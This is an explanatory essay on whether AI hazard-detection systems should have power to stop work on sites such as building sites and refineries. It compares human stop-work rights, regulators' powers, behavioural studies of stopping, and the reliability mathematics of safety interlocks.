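# Should AI Systems Be Allowed to Issue Stop-Work Orders on Hazardous Sites?

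## What is a stop-work order, and who can give one today?

A stop-work order is an instruction to halt a task, a machine or a whole site until an authorized person lifts it. On building sites, in mines, on drilling rigs and in refineries, workers, employers, officials and simple automatic devices share the power to stop work. Employers now also use AI to look for hazards through cameras and sensors, which raises the question of whether those systems should have that power too.

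Suppose an excavator on a building site is reversing while its operator looks the other way, and a worker on foot steps into its path. Software analysing pictures from a camera covering the ground behind it flags a person in the danger zone. The software could sound a buzzer in the cab, cut the drive and let the operator restart it by pressing a button, lock the machine until a supervisor has walked over, or halt every vehicle on the site. Engineers could build any of these responses, so the harder question is which ones the system may use.

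In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) argues that stopping is an institutional practice and that the red button is only its visible part. Someone has to decide what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. His simplest example is the stop button beside an escalator, where the hazard is plain to see and anyone present may press the button without asking. Few hazardous workplaces are that simple. In those workplaces, the power to stop work comes from four sources: the worker's right to refuse, the employer's standing permission, orders from regulators or courts, and automatic devices.

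### The right to refuse

The individual worker has the narrowest power, and in the United States its limits come from the Supreme Court's decision in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). At Whirlpool's plant in Marion, Ohio, overhead conveyors carried appliance parts, and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught whatever fell off. Maintenance workers climbed up to clear the screen, and several had fallen partly through. On June 28, 1974, one fell to his death. The company made some repairs and forbade anyone to step on the screen or its frame. Twelve days later, a foreman told two maintenance men, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, to do their usual work on a section of the old screen. They refused. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

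A Labor Department regulation protected refusals of this kind under strict conditions, and the Court unanimously upheld it. The worker must act in good faith, and a reasonable person in the same position would have to see a real danger of death or serious injury. There must be too little time to go through the normal enforcement channels. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to fix the problem, without success.

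Even then, the right is limited. Workers may keep themselves out of danger, but they cannot order the employer to correct the hazard or clear other people out of the area. They also risk being disciplined or dismissed if a court later finds their refusal unreasonable or in bad faith. The justices left open whether Whirlpool owed the two men their six hours' pay. On the building site, the right might let the worker on foot refuse to work behind the excavator, but it would not give a colleague who saw the danger from across the yard the power to stop the machine.

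### The employer's permission

Many employers fill that gap with stop-work authority, a standing permission, often a duty, for any worker to halt work they believe is unsafe. Unlike the right to refuse, it covers other people's work. In *Stop-work authority*, from the trade magazine Safety+Health, Eric Bertolet, a safety manager at the contractor TOPCOR, says an effective policy has to let employees stop unsafe work whoever is doing it. The usual procedure, as Bertolet outlines it for SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, is to stop the work, notify the people affected and their supervisors, investigate, correct the hazard, have a designated person restart the job, and follow up.

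Federal law does not generally require American employers to have a stop-work programme, so the terms depend on the company and the union, if there is one. Policies differ most on who can end a stop. The United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide for the union's local branches, recommends that a stop last until the workers, the union and management are all satisfied. Under a similar agreement at Chevron Phillips Chemical, work resumes only after the affected personnel have discussed the safety issues and reached consensus. At the Delaware City refinery, a disputed stop goes first to the supervisor and union steward, then to the department manager and the local union president, who report to the refinery manager. Nobody there loses pay for refusing work, even if the danger turns out not to have existed, an assurance that Deemer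 and Cornwell did not have.

In a few industries governments have made some version of this compulsory. As the Steelworkers note, federal construction rules give a crane operator the authority to refuse a load until a qualified person has determined that it is safe. California's refinery rule, in force since October 2017, is more elaborate. The California Department of Industrial Relations requires refineries to have procedures with three tiers:

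- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any employee may recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut down a process, partly or completely.
- The qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown.

The employer must document both the recommendations and the shutdowns, so a recommendation that the operator turns down is still recorded. Amendments proposed in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025) would leave all three tiers unchanged.

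Offshore drilling rules give stop-work authority to more people. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates drilling in federal waters, made this authority a federal requirement in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). Under the current text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, everyone on a facility has the authority and responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent danger, which includes serious harm to the environment. Anyone who receives the instruction must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must ensure that it stops in an orderly and safe way. Each facility must also identify one person with "ultimate work authority", and work can resume only when that person determines that the danger does not exist or has passed. The decision must be recorded in writing.

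The Nordic countries give the power to safety representatives, employees who act for their colleagues on health and safety, but differ over what happens when the employer disagrees. In Sweden, the employer cannot lift the stop alone, according to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*. If the employer accepts that there is a serious and immediate danger, work resumes once the representative agrees that it is safe. If not, the employer calls the authority, which normally inspects on the same or the following day and either prohibits the work or lets it continue. Similarly, a halt in Norway lasts until the authority decides, according to the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*. The halt may go no further than the representative considers necessary, and the representative is not liable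 for the employer's losses. Finland also protects its representatives from liability, but their stop is much weaker. The employer may order the work to continue after making sure that no imminent and serious hazard exists, under the statute in Finlex, the state's legal database.

### Regulators and courts

In most American workplaces, a government safety inspector has less power to stop work than a Swedish safety representative. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, aims to inspect on the day it receives a report of imminent danger, and by the next day at the latest. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the inspector then asks the employer to remove people from the hazard. If the employer refuses and the danger is immediate, the inspector gets permission to post a notice of alleged imminent danger and tells employees that they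 may refuse to work in the area. Senior officials and government lawyers are responsible for seeking a restraining order from a federal court. The manual states that OSHA itself cannot close a worksite or make employees leave the danger area.

Ordinary penalties are slower still, because an employer that contests a citation postpones the deadline for fixing the hazard. After the death at Whirlpool, OSHA cited the company and proposed a $600 penalty. The review commission upheld the citation nearly five years after the accident and then allowed six more months to correct the screen.

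Congress chose this arrangement deliberately. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account in *Whirlpool*, bills before Congress in 1970 would have let Labor Department officials shut down all or part of a plant in an emergency, for up to five days under the House bill and 72 hours under the Senate's. Opponents objected that officials could cripple a business without involving a judge, and feared that the power would draw the government into disputes between employers and unions. Dominick Daniels, the sponsor of the House bill, conceded that business groups' fear of abuse was widespread, though he knew of no documentation for it. He dropped the provision and predicted that the Secretary of Labor could get a court order "within a matter of minutes rather than hours". The Senate kept its provision, but the committee that reconciled the two bills removed it.

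In mines, by contrast, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger determines how much of the mine it affects and orders the operator to withdraw everyone from that area, apart from a few exempt persons, under the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining*. The inspector must put the order in writing, sign it, and describe the danger and the area in detail. The order remains in effect until an inspector finds that the danger and its causes are gone. The operator has 30 days to ask a review commission to cancel it, but neither the commission nor a court may suspend it in the meantime. The U.S. Code also provides for withdrawal when an operator has failed to correct a violation in time and has no good case for an extension.

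An inspector who finds a collapsing face in a quarry can clear the area on the spot, while one who finds a collapsing trench on a building site has to persuade the employer or wait for a judge. The danger may be the same, but Congress was more willing to trust the quarry inspector's judgement before anyone had reviewed it. Much of the disagreement over AI is also about how far to trust a judgement before it is reviewed.

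### Automatic devices

An interlock is a device that automatically prevents or halts an operation when a set condition is met, such as a switch that cuts power to a press when someone opens the guard. It acts without anyone's approval because engineers chose the condition in advance.

Like an interlock, the camera behind the excavator can cut the drive within a moment. But its decision is closer to a worker's or an inspector's, because it must estimate from an image whether a shape is a person and whether that person is in danger. None of the human powers to stop work fits it. The right to refuse protects someone with a reasonable fear of death or injury, offshore authority belongs to personnel, Finnish representatives are elected, and a mine order needs the signature of the person who made it. Perez finds few binding rules on stopping in AI-specific law. That leaves the employer's control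 over its own equipment, which a contractor uses to connect the camera to the excavator's drive, just as it would to fit a guard switch. For now, this is the most straightforward way for an AI system to acquire any stopping power.

### Force and scope

These powers can be compared by force and scope. At the weakest level of force, the person in charge can decline the advice to stop. A provisional stop halts the work, but a person on the spot can cancel it. A binding stop lasts until a named person releases it, even if the people doing the work disagree. Scope is how much the stop halts, from one machine or task to the whole site. Most real stops fall somewhere in that range. For example, a mine inspector's order may clear one area while the rest of the mine keeps working.

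| Who stops the work | Scope | Force | Who decides whether work goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee at a California refinery, by recommendation | Up to a whole process | Advice | The operator in charge |
| OSHA inspector, by posted notice | The area of the danger | Advice | The employer, unless a court intervenes |
| Finnish safety representative | Work of the employees represented | Provisional | The employer, after making sure there is no such hazard |
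| Swedish safety representative | The dangerous work | Binding | The representative and employer together, or the authority |
| Anyone on a US offshore facility | The dangerous work | Binding | The person with ultimate work authority |
| Federal mine inspector | The affected area of the mine | Binding | A federal inspector |

The table has no row for the right to refuse because it stops only the refuser's own work. Binding powers to stop other people's work come with a way to end the stop that does not depend on the person whose work is at issue. This is a large part of why it is tolerable to grant these powers, including to everyone on board in the offshore case.

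The excavator camera could fall almost anywhere on these scales. A buzzer in the cab is advice about one machine. Cutting the drive until the operator presses a button is a provisional stop of that machine, and the stop becomes binding if only the site supervisor can release the drive. If it also covers the lorries and ground crew working on the same excavation, it is a stop of the task. A single sighting of a person behind a machine is good evidence for halting that machine, but not for halting the crane on the far side of the site. A crack opening along the trench wall would make stopping the whole excavation easier to justify.

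Letting an AI system sound a buzzer raises little objection in principle, and interlocks have long been a precedent for briefly halting one machine. A binding order to clear a site, however, would give software a power over employers that Congress refused to give federal safety officials in 1970. The dispute is therefore over which combinations of force and scope an AI system's power to stop work should have.

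## When do workers stop dangerous work, and when do they carry on?

Many workers already have the authority to stop dangerous work. A common argument for giving machines the same authority is that workers often see a hazard but carry on anyway. How much a machine would help depends on why they carry on. It could help if they are afraid of angering a foreman, but it could not supply missing equipment.

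### The escalator at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, outside Boston. The moving steps caught his shirt and pulled it tight around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before a passerby called 911, roughly 18 minutes later. Press accounts that Perez cites add that two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button before a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

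A passenger who stops an escalator has no foreman to answer to and no wages to lose, so the riders' inaction needs another explanation. Some may not have understood what they were seeing. Another possibility is the bystander effect, which the social psychologists Darley and Latané popularised after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. People are less likely to help when others are present, because each feels less responsible and takes the others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect*, an article in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, applies the idea to workplaces. If everybody on a site is allowed to stop the job, each person may wait for somebody else to do it.

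Inaction on this scale seems to be unusual. Perez cites a study by Richard Philpot and colleagues of security-camera footage from several countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. On July 31, a woman's clothing caught in the same Davis station escalator, and this time a fellow rider hit the stop button, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). She injured her hand. Her accident may have been less serious from the start, but a fast stop clearly matters when someone is caught in machinery. A sensor wired to the motor, if it could recognise a trapped person, could have stopped the escalator without waiting for anyone to feel responsible.

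### What workers say holds them back

*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports on ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. It concludes that the decision to stop depends on procedures, equipment and the people nearby, as well as on the individual's willingness. A later study, *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), lists the obstacles that came up in those groups. Workers feared how others would respond, doubted that colleagues would find them credible, worried about their jobs, and disagreed about whether a task was dangerous. A written policy helped because workers could point to it as their reason for stopping, and support from managers and teammates also made stopping easier.

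*Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017), a master's thesis at Lund University, draws on interviews with six people with experience of hazardous industries in Western Canada. It found that formal schemes, though well meant, had become counterproductive because stopping work brought bureaucracy and a possible reprimand. A casual word to a colleague in the line of fire worked better, although the employer's reporting system might then treat the hazard as a near miss. Six interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest one reason a company with a generous policy might record few stops even when its workers look out for each other.

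Both studies relied on what people told the researchers about stopping work. David Provan, a co-author of the focus-group study, acknowledged in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, that the team never saw a stop-work decision as it happened. People may remember dramatic confrontations better than the many times someone put down a tool and waited.

### Counting stops in South Korea

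Company records may be no better a guide, because the published counts vary so widely. Under South Korean law, workers may stop and leave when they judge that an accident is imminent, and employers may not punish them for a legitimate stop. Some of the largest contractors publish how often this happens. *The 'Right to Stop Work' to Prevent Industrial Accidents*, a Korean news report from Bizhankook, lists single-year totals ranging from 236,334 cases at Samsung C&T and 130,993 at Daewoo E&C to 1,149 at HDC Hyundai Development Company and 95 at GS E&C. Two other leading contractors disclosed no figures, and the labour ministry does not collect them.

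Sites run by large builders in the same country can hardly differ in danger by a factor of almost 2,500, so most of the gap must come from what each company counts and how easily workers can report. Samsung C&T's *Stop Work Authority for Worker Participation and Communication* reports 654,957 cases from March 2021 to December 2025, or about 370 a day. The company describes the scheme as a way to report risks and get them fixed, and workers use it through a phone app, so the total probably includes many small corrections that delayed work by minutes or not at all.

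Samsung C&T has also removed several of the obstacles that the gas workers described. It keeps reporters anonymous, covers labour costs lost to a stop, bans retaliation in its subcontractors' contracts and aims to respond within two hours. In its own 2024 survey of 3,832 people, 89.1% said they had seen a correction finished in that time. The shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries announced similar protections in March 2026 (*SHI Leads Safety Culture by Strengthening the 'Right to Stop Work'*, 2026). It promised to pay subcontractors for hours lost to a stop, which they would otherwise have to cover themselves. The shipyard also uses AI surveillance to watch for fires, but the announced right to stop work belongs to the workers.

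Workers give a gloomier account. The Korean Construction Workers' Union surveyed 1,660 people who had worked on sites run by the ten largest contractors. Only 17.3% felt they really had the right to stop work, while 72% had never asked to stop and 11% had asked and been ignored. Since these groups make up the whole sample, nearly four in ten of those who asked appear to have been ignored. The 72% are harder to interpret, because they may have been afraid to ask or may never have faced a danger that seemed serious enough.

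Both the companies and the union have an interest in how these numbers look, and none of the figures measures how many accidents the stops prevented. Still, they suggest that people will use the power readily when they lose little by stopping. They also point to one advantage of a machine, since a supervisor cannot ignore an excavator that has lost its drive the way they can ignore a worker's request.

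### Crews who stop on most days

The researchers who watched people at work found much less reluctance to stop. Jop Havinga, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, spent three months inside a water utility, partly riding in its repair trucks. He wrote up the analysis of stopping with Kym Bancroft and Andrew Rae, and Rae also co-wrote the focus-group study. The analysis is based mainly on six crews, ten operators in all, and on five interviews. The crews fixed burst mains, leaks and broken valves, often beside traffic. Some operators worked alone on smaller jobs, and others worked in pairs with an excavator.

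Havinga and colleagues counted a stop whenever a crew considered or decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with its standard members. By that definition, stops were routine, occurring on more than half of the days observed. Operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, sometimes after only looking at the site. Pairs with an excavator stopped less often, but still more than once a week on average.

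Operators usually stopped a job by handing it back to the dispatchers with a description of what it needed. They might do this because another crew had better tools or more people, because the repair would outlast the shift, or because it would cut off many households around dinner time. They also mentioned fatigue and noise at night. They saw these as decisions about the best way to get the job done, not as safety decisions, and newcomers learned when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade.

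Operators could stop a job without first having to win an argument. Dispatchers expected some jobs to come back, because members of the public had reported the faults and often described them badly. Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not been punished. One said that if you stop because you feel unsafe, "people take you seriously". This acceptance helped, but the arrangement worked because somebody else could then do the job under better conditions.

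Checklists had almost no effect on whether crews stopped work. Before certain hazardous activities, an operator had to mark on a tablet checklist whether each safety measure was in place. If any was missing, work could not go ahead without special permission. All but one of the crews said at least one list they had filled in that day contained items they considered impossible. Some ticked those items anyway, some left them blank and some put a cross. Crews also disagreed about what counted as "machinery" or an "authorised person", yet they did the work in much the same way. If a crew had stopped because of an impossible item, the next crew would have arrived with the same standard tools and met the same item.

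Havinga saw a checklist requirement lead to a stop only once. Before leaving the yard, an operator suspected that a job was on the train lines. At the site he confirmed that it was inside a rail corridor, then called the dispatcher and his supervisor to say it needed a rail observer. He had not opened the checklist, because he already knew the rule. Stopping made sense to him because the dispatcher could arrange an observer, which would make the job safer.

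Daily vehicle inspections had a similar weakness. One operator estimated that a two-person crew would need two hours to complete all of them thoroughly. Crews gave less attention to items they said they lacked the skill to judge, and to whether excavators were clean, because the depots had no facilities for washing them.

The same practical reasoning could lead a crew to keep working when stopping might have been wiser. Operators were more reluctant to leave when a household had no water, when they had already dug a hole that would endanger passersby, or when no replacement crew was free. At the most remote depot, where people heard what happened to the jobs they handed back, operators talked more about the burden on colleagues.

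The study does not show that workers in general readily stop dangerous work. Its definition covers many decisions that had little to do with danger, such as avoiding cutting off customers' water at dinnertime, and it concerns one employer that already made handovers easy. On the podcast, Provan asked how the findings fitted with a pilot who refuses to take off or an operator who shuts down a nuclear plant. Havinga accepted that many stop-work decisions are probably difficult, but expected that employers could avoid a good number of them by organising work differently. Havinga and colleagues recommend giving crews other ways to complete a job, such as calling in a specialised team, and doubt that assertiveness training and written permission are the best support.

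### Pilots who land anyway

Airline pilots have only seconds to decide whether to abandon a landing, though they can nearly always try again. An approach to a runway is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is too fast, off its path, sinking too quickly or not yet set up for landing. Airline rules then normally require a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing, climb away and try again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, estimated that pilots went around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Since 3.5 to 4% of all approaches were unstable, roughly one landing in every 25 to 30 went ahead against the rules.

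More recent figures are no better. *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* (2025), a report by Australia's transport investigator, the ATSB, cites data showing that crews continue more than 97% of unstable approaches in large air transport operations. The crew in this case also continued. In February 2025 their jet, carrying 53 people, was too high, too fast and descending too quickly as it passed 1,000 feet. They could now see outside and wrongly believed that they had until 500 feet to meet the criteria for a stable approach. At 500 feet they judged the aircraft stable, although it was still too fast and they had not noticed that the flaps were in the wrong position. They corrected the flaps and landed without incident.

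Good outcomes like that one can mislead people about the risk. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), a British safety notice, warns that crews can take an uneventful landing as proof that the margin was acceptable. The regulator had seen an increase in landings from unstable approaches. Its data for 2024 and 2025 indicate that an unstable approach is 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse event if the crew continues it, most often a hard or deep landing or a tail strike.

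The Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots for the Flight Safety Foundation to find out why they continue unstable approaches. It asked each pilot to recall one such approach and the minutes before they decided whether to land or go around. Some pilots had done both from unstable approaches in the previous five years, and Presage randomly assigned them to describe one or the other. The averages below, on a six-point scale, come from those pilots.

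| Pilots' rating of the event or of themselves | Recalled a go-around | Recalled landing anyway | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 | Yes |
| The company would support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 | No |
| Confidence in flying a go-around | 5.29 | 5.34 | No |
| Willingness to challenge the crew | 4.92 | 4.96 | No |
| Fatigue | 2.75 | 2.92 | No |

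Pilots who landed were about as confident of company support as those who went around, and no more tired. The main difference was that they thought the approach was manageable. Social pressure also had some influence. Blajev and Curtis report that pilots who landed were more likely to feel pressure from the crew and to hold back because of the cockpit hierarchy. Of those who went around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed.

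The survey has two weaknesses. The events had happened about three years earlier on average, and pilots who had landed safely might remember the danger as smaller than it had seemed. Random assignment also could not make the events alike. Pilots recalling a go-around reported wind shear and poor visibility more often, so some of those approaches probably were more dangerous. The rules may also be too broad. The Flight Safety Foundation concluded that its own guidance might encourage go-arounds from approaches of very low risk, so pilots who ignored a rule had not always missed a hazard.

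Even so, the gap is hard to attribute to human nature, since a couple of airlines reported compliance close to 100%. Blajev and Curtis blame management for much of the difference. Only 164 of 880 visits to a companion survey for airline managers led to a completed form, which they took as a first sign of disengagement. They urge airlines to set compliance targets and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They also want automatic alerts for unstable approaches at airlines that have the means to install them, and think these could improve crews' decisions more than any other single measure.

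### What a machine would change

A machine that can stop work has no job to lose and no standing with the crew to protect. It does not defer to the most experienced person on site, tire towards the end of a shift or assume that someone else will act. These advantages matter most when a person has no time to overcome their hesitation. If an excavator is reversing towards someone on foot, a colleague across the yard has to notice, decide that the danger is real, risk looking foolish and get the operator's attention. A camera system that can cut the drive still has to detect the person and judge the danger correctly, but it can then stop the excavator without hesitating or alerting the operator. The halt also causes little disruption, because work can resume once the person has moved away.

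Managers could still exert pressure, but they would have to do it earlier and on different people. Instead of reprimanding a worker for stopping the job, a manager could tell a technician to make the camera less sensitive or disconnect it. That may be an improvement, because the choice then falls to a few people who have time to think, and the employer can record their decision.

The pilots more often misjudged the situation than lacked the nerve to stop, and instruments have an advantage here too, because a long run of uneventful landings does not change their readings of speed or rate of descent. But for this failure to stop, one of the best documented, Blajev and Curtis recommend an automatic alert that leaves the decision with the crew. The Civil Aviation Authority also maintains that the aircraft's commander may continue if an identifiable hazard makes the go-around riskier than landing.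 Automatic alerts suit aviation unusually well because aircraft already measure many of the criteria, whereas few building-site hazards have such readily available measurements.

An automated system would have helped the water crews least. If the utility had enforced its checklists with software that locked the excavator until the operator ticked every item, crews that considered an item impossible would have ticked it anyway, as some already did, or left the pipe leaking for the next crew, who would have faced the same lock. In the rail corridor, software could have compared the job's location with a railway map before anyone left the yard, and the dispatcher could have booked the observer. Such a system would need access to the schedule but no power to stop work. For a long halt to a whole task, an employer would do better to have the stop also summon whatever resolves it, such as a supervisor,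 the right equipment or a crew that can do the job safely.

An automatic system could also weaken the informal habits that keep people safe. Greenshields found that workers preferred a quiet word to a formal stop, partly because of the possible reprimand. If a camera logs every lapse and managers use the log for discipline, workers will have a reason to stay out of its view. Diffusion of responsibility might also extend to machines, so that a worker who trusts the camera to halt the excavator is slower to shout. An employer could reduce the first risk by following up on logged lapses without punishing them, as Blajev and Curtis recommend airlines do with unstable landings. The second risk is a reason for every worker to keep the authority to stop the job, and to practise using it, after the camera is installed.

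## How do automatic interlocks stop dangerous processes without asking anyone?

Refineries, chemical plants and mines use interlocks far more complex than a switch on a press guard. Engineers have worked out in some detail how far they can trust these devices, and their methods offer a standard for judging an AI system with the power to stop work.

### From sensor to valve

The most developed kind of interlock is the safety instrumented system. It has sensors, a logic unit that processes their readings, and devices such as valves that carry out the shutdown, all separate from the plant's normal controls. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020), a process-safety conference paper, describes one for a pipeline in which pipework built for 139 bar leads into pipework built for only 48 bar. Three instruments measure the pressure. When at least two of them read 48 bar, the logic unit closes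 two shutdown valves, without anyone in the control room having to notice the problem or agree that it is serious. The valves sit one behind the other, so either can stop the flow alone.

Engineers call an event that requires a shutdown a demand. A safety instrumented system has to shut the process down when there is a demand and leave it running when there is none. It can fail by not acting on a demand, which is a missed hazard, or by acting without one, which is a false stop, or what process engineers call a spurious trip.

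Most safety systems shut the process down when they lose power or certain parts fail, although this causes more false shutdowns (*Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, 2016). *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, an explainer from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, describes the usual circuit. Current flows while all is well, and a sensor signals danger by opening a switch and interrupting it. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so it shuts the plant down too. Valves can work the same way, closing if the air line that holds them open breaks.

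Some faults still leave the plant unprotected. If a switch's contacts weld together, current keeps flowing however high the pressure goes, and if a valve jams, it stays open. Neither fault shows until someone tests the system or an emergency occurs.

A contractor could wire the camera behind an excavator on the same principle, so that a cut cable or a dark lens halts the machine. This would protect workers if the camera failed, but not if the software received a clear picture and failed to recognise the person in it, because its output would then be the same as for an empty yard.

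### How often the stop fails to work

A shutdown system may go years without being needed, so a fault can stay hidden for a long time. Built-in diagnostics catch some faults soon after they occur. The rest, which engineers call dangerous undetected failures, are found only in a test or an emergency. The usual measure of this risk is the probability of failure on demand. Vatn (2022) points out in *TPK4120*, lecture notes from a Norwegian university, that this is strictly the chance that the system is unable to work at a given moment, whether or not an emergency happens then.

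Suppose a pressure sensor develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years on average, and a technician tests it every year. The sensor almost certainly works just after a test. The chance that it has failed then climbs steadily to about 0.02 before the next test, averaging about 0.01 over the year. This average is λτ/2, where λ is the failure rate and τ is the time between tests. Daily tests would lower it to about 0.00003. The average chance of failure therefore depends on maintenance as much as on the device, and an employer who skips the tests loses protection without seeing any change in how the plant runs.

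IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels by their average probability of failing on demand. Level 1 covers probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so a level 4 function must fail on average in fewer than one in 10,000 demands.

This scale suits equipment that rarely has to act. People might step behind an excavator several times a day. Somebody would probably walk into the danger zone within hours of a fault, so a yearly test would be almost useless. For functions used often, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour. Level 1 covers rates between one failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million hours. The sensor in the example, with one dangerous failure in about 438,000 hours, would meet level 1.

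### How often it stops for nothing

IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industries, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false trips for every safety function. Ye writes that engineers often ignore this requirement. They concentrate on failures to act, and neither IEC 61511 nor IEC 61508 gives a formula for false trips. IEC 61508 classes the faults that cause false trips as "safe failures" because they leave the process in its safe state.

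Ye argues that false trips are a safety problem as well as a loss of production, because operators who lose trust in a system may bypass it and every restart is an opportunity for human error. A false trip can also be dangerous in itself. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of an airbag inflating in a moving car.

Lundteigen and Rausand trace false trips to several causes. A component may break in a way that triggers the shutdown, or the system may trip because it has detected a fault in itself. A working sensor can also respond to the wrong thing. A flame detector may mistake reflected sunlight for a fire, or pick up a real flame from an authorized welder. Better hardware does little to prevent false trips from working sensors, which are probably the kind an AI camera would cause most often. A contractor could still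 set a maximum rate for them before connecting the camera to the excavator.

### Letting sensors vote

Engineers can reduce missed hazards or false stops by installing several sensors and choosing how many must signal danger before the system trips, a method called voting. With one-out-of-two voting, either of two sensors can trip the system. Two-out-of-two voting requires both sensors, and two-out-of-three requires any two of three.

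The table uses Vatn's simplified formulas for failure on demand and Ye's for false trips. As before, λ is 0.02 dangerous undetected failures a year and τ is one year. Each sensor also has a rate s of 0.05 safe failures a year, which make it falsely signal danger, and a repair time r of 24 hours (0.0027 of a year). The formulas assume that the sensors are identical and fail independently.

| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | False trips a year |
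|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λτ/2 = 0.01 | s = 0.05 |
| One-out-of-two | (λτ)²/3 = 0.00013 | 2s = 0.1 |
| Two-out-of-two | λτ = 0.02 | 2s²r = 0.000014 |
| Two-out-of-three | (λτ)² = 0.0004 | 6s²r = 0.00004 |

With one-out-of-two voting, the interlock misses a hazard only if both sensors have failed. At a time t after the last test, the chance of that is about (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the year. Either sensor can cause a false trip, so there are twice as many as with a single sensor. With two-out-of-two voting, one failed sensor is enough to block the stop, so the risk of failing to stop the process is twice that of a single sensor. But a false trip requires the second sensor to fail while the first is under repair, which would happen about once in 73,000 years.

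Two-out-of-three voting is a compromise between one-out-of-two and two-out-of-two voting. Three sensors make three possible pairs, so it is three times as likely to miss a hazard as one-out-of-two and has three times as many false trips as two-out-of-two. It is still far better than a single sensor on both measures. Kenexis reports that it is popular for functions at levels 2 and 3 in plants that cannot tolerate the false trips of one-out-of-two voting.

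If technicians test both sensors in a one-out-of-two pair on the same day, the chance that each has failed peaks at the same time, just before the next test. Vatn calculates that testing them half an interval apart, six months in this example, would cut the probability of failure by 38%.

In Ye's pipeline, the sensors, the logic unit and the valves must all work, so their probabilities of failure roughly add up. If a single valve had to close the pipe and failed as often as the single sensor in the table, three voting sensors could not bring the system's probability of failure below 0.01. Likewise, perfect recognition of people would not help much if the excavator's brakes were unreliable.

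### When the sensors fail together

The very small numbers in the table depend on the assumption that sensors fail independently. But sensors of the same make may share a design flaw, and a technician who miscalibrates one may miscalibrate the others. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The simplest way to model them is to assume that a fixed share, β, of each sensor's failures affects all the sensors at once.

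With two-out-of-three voting, the probability of failure on demand is βλτ/2 + ((1 − β)λτ)², and the false trip rate is βs + 6((1 − β)s)²r. The first term in each formula comes from shared failures, which voting does not reduce.

With a β of 5%, shared failures contribute 0.0005 to the probability of failure on demand, and independent failures contribute 0.00036. The total, 0.00086, is more than double the earlier result. False trips increase much more, from one in about 24,000 years to one in about 400, and shared failures cause nearly all of them. Under this model, adding more sensors of the same type could not bring the probability of failure on demand below 0.0005.

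| Share of failures common to all three sensors | Probability of failure on demand | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004 | 0.00004 |
| 5% | 0.00086 | 0.0025 |
| 20% | 0.0023 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.0051 | 0.025 |
| All | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The last row matches a single sensor because three sensors that always fail together are no better than one. Using the same share for both columns is a simplification. Lundteigen and Rausand use separate values for dangerous failures and false trips, since the causes may differ. For example, a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early.

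Even 0.00086 may be too low. Vatn also describes the PDS method, developed by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, which doubles the β for a pair of sensors when the system uses two-out-of-three voting, because three sensors give more chances for two to fail together. That raises the probability of failure on demand to about 0.0014 and moves the sensors from the level 3 range to level 2.

Suppose a contractor fits three cameras to the excavator, all running the same AI model, and requires two to agree. If the cameras view the ground from different angles, a splash of mud or a parked lorry will seldom block all three. But if the model is poor at recognising crouching people, all three may miss the same worker. Two may also mistake the same shadow for a person. Voting would reduce errors from blocked views much more than errors from the model, and the contractor has no easy way to know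 which kind is more common.

These formulas describe sensors that work when new and break later, so regular tests limit how long a fault lasts. A model's blind spot is there from installation. If the model cannot recognise a crouching worker, a technician who tests the camera every morning by walking upright behind the machine will never find the problem. Vatn notes that IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures, whereas the PDS method adds a term for systematic failures, which regular tests do not reveal. For an AI camera, that term could easily be the largest.

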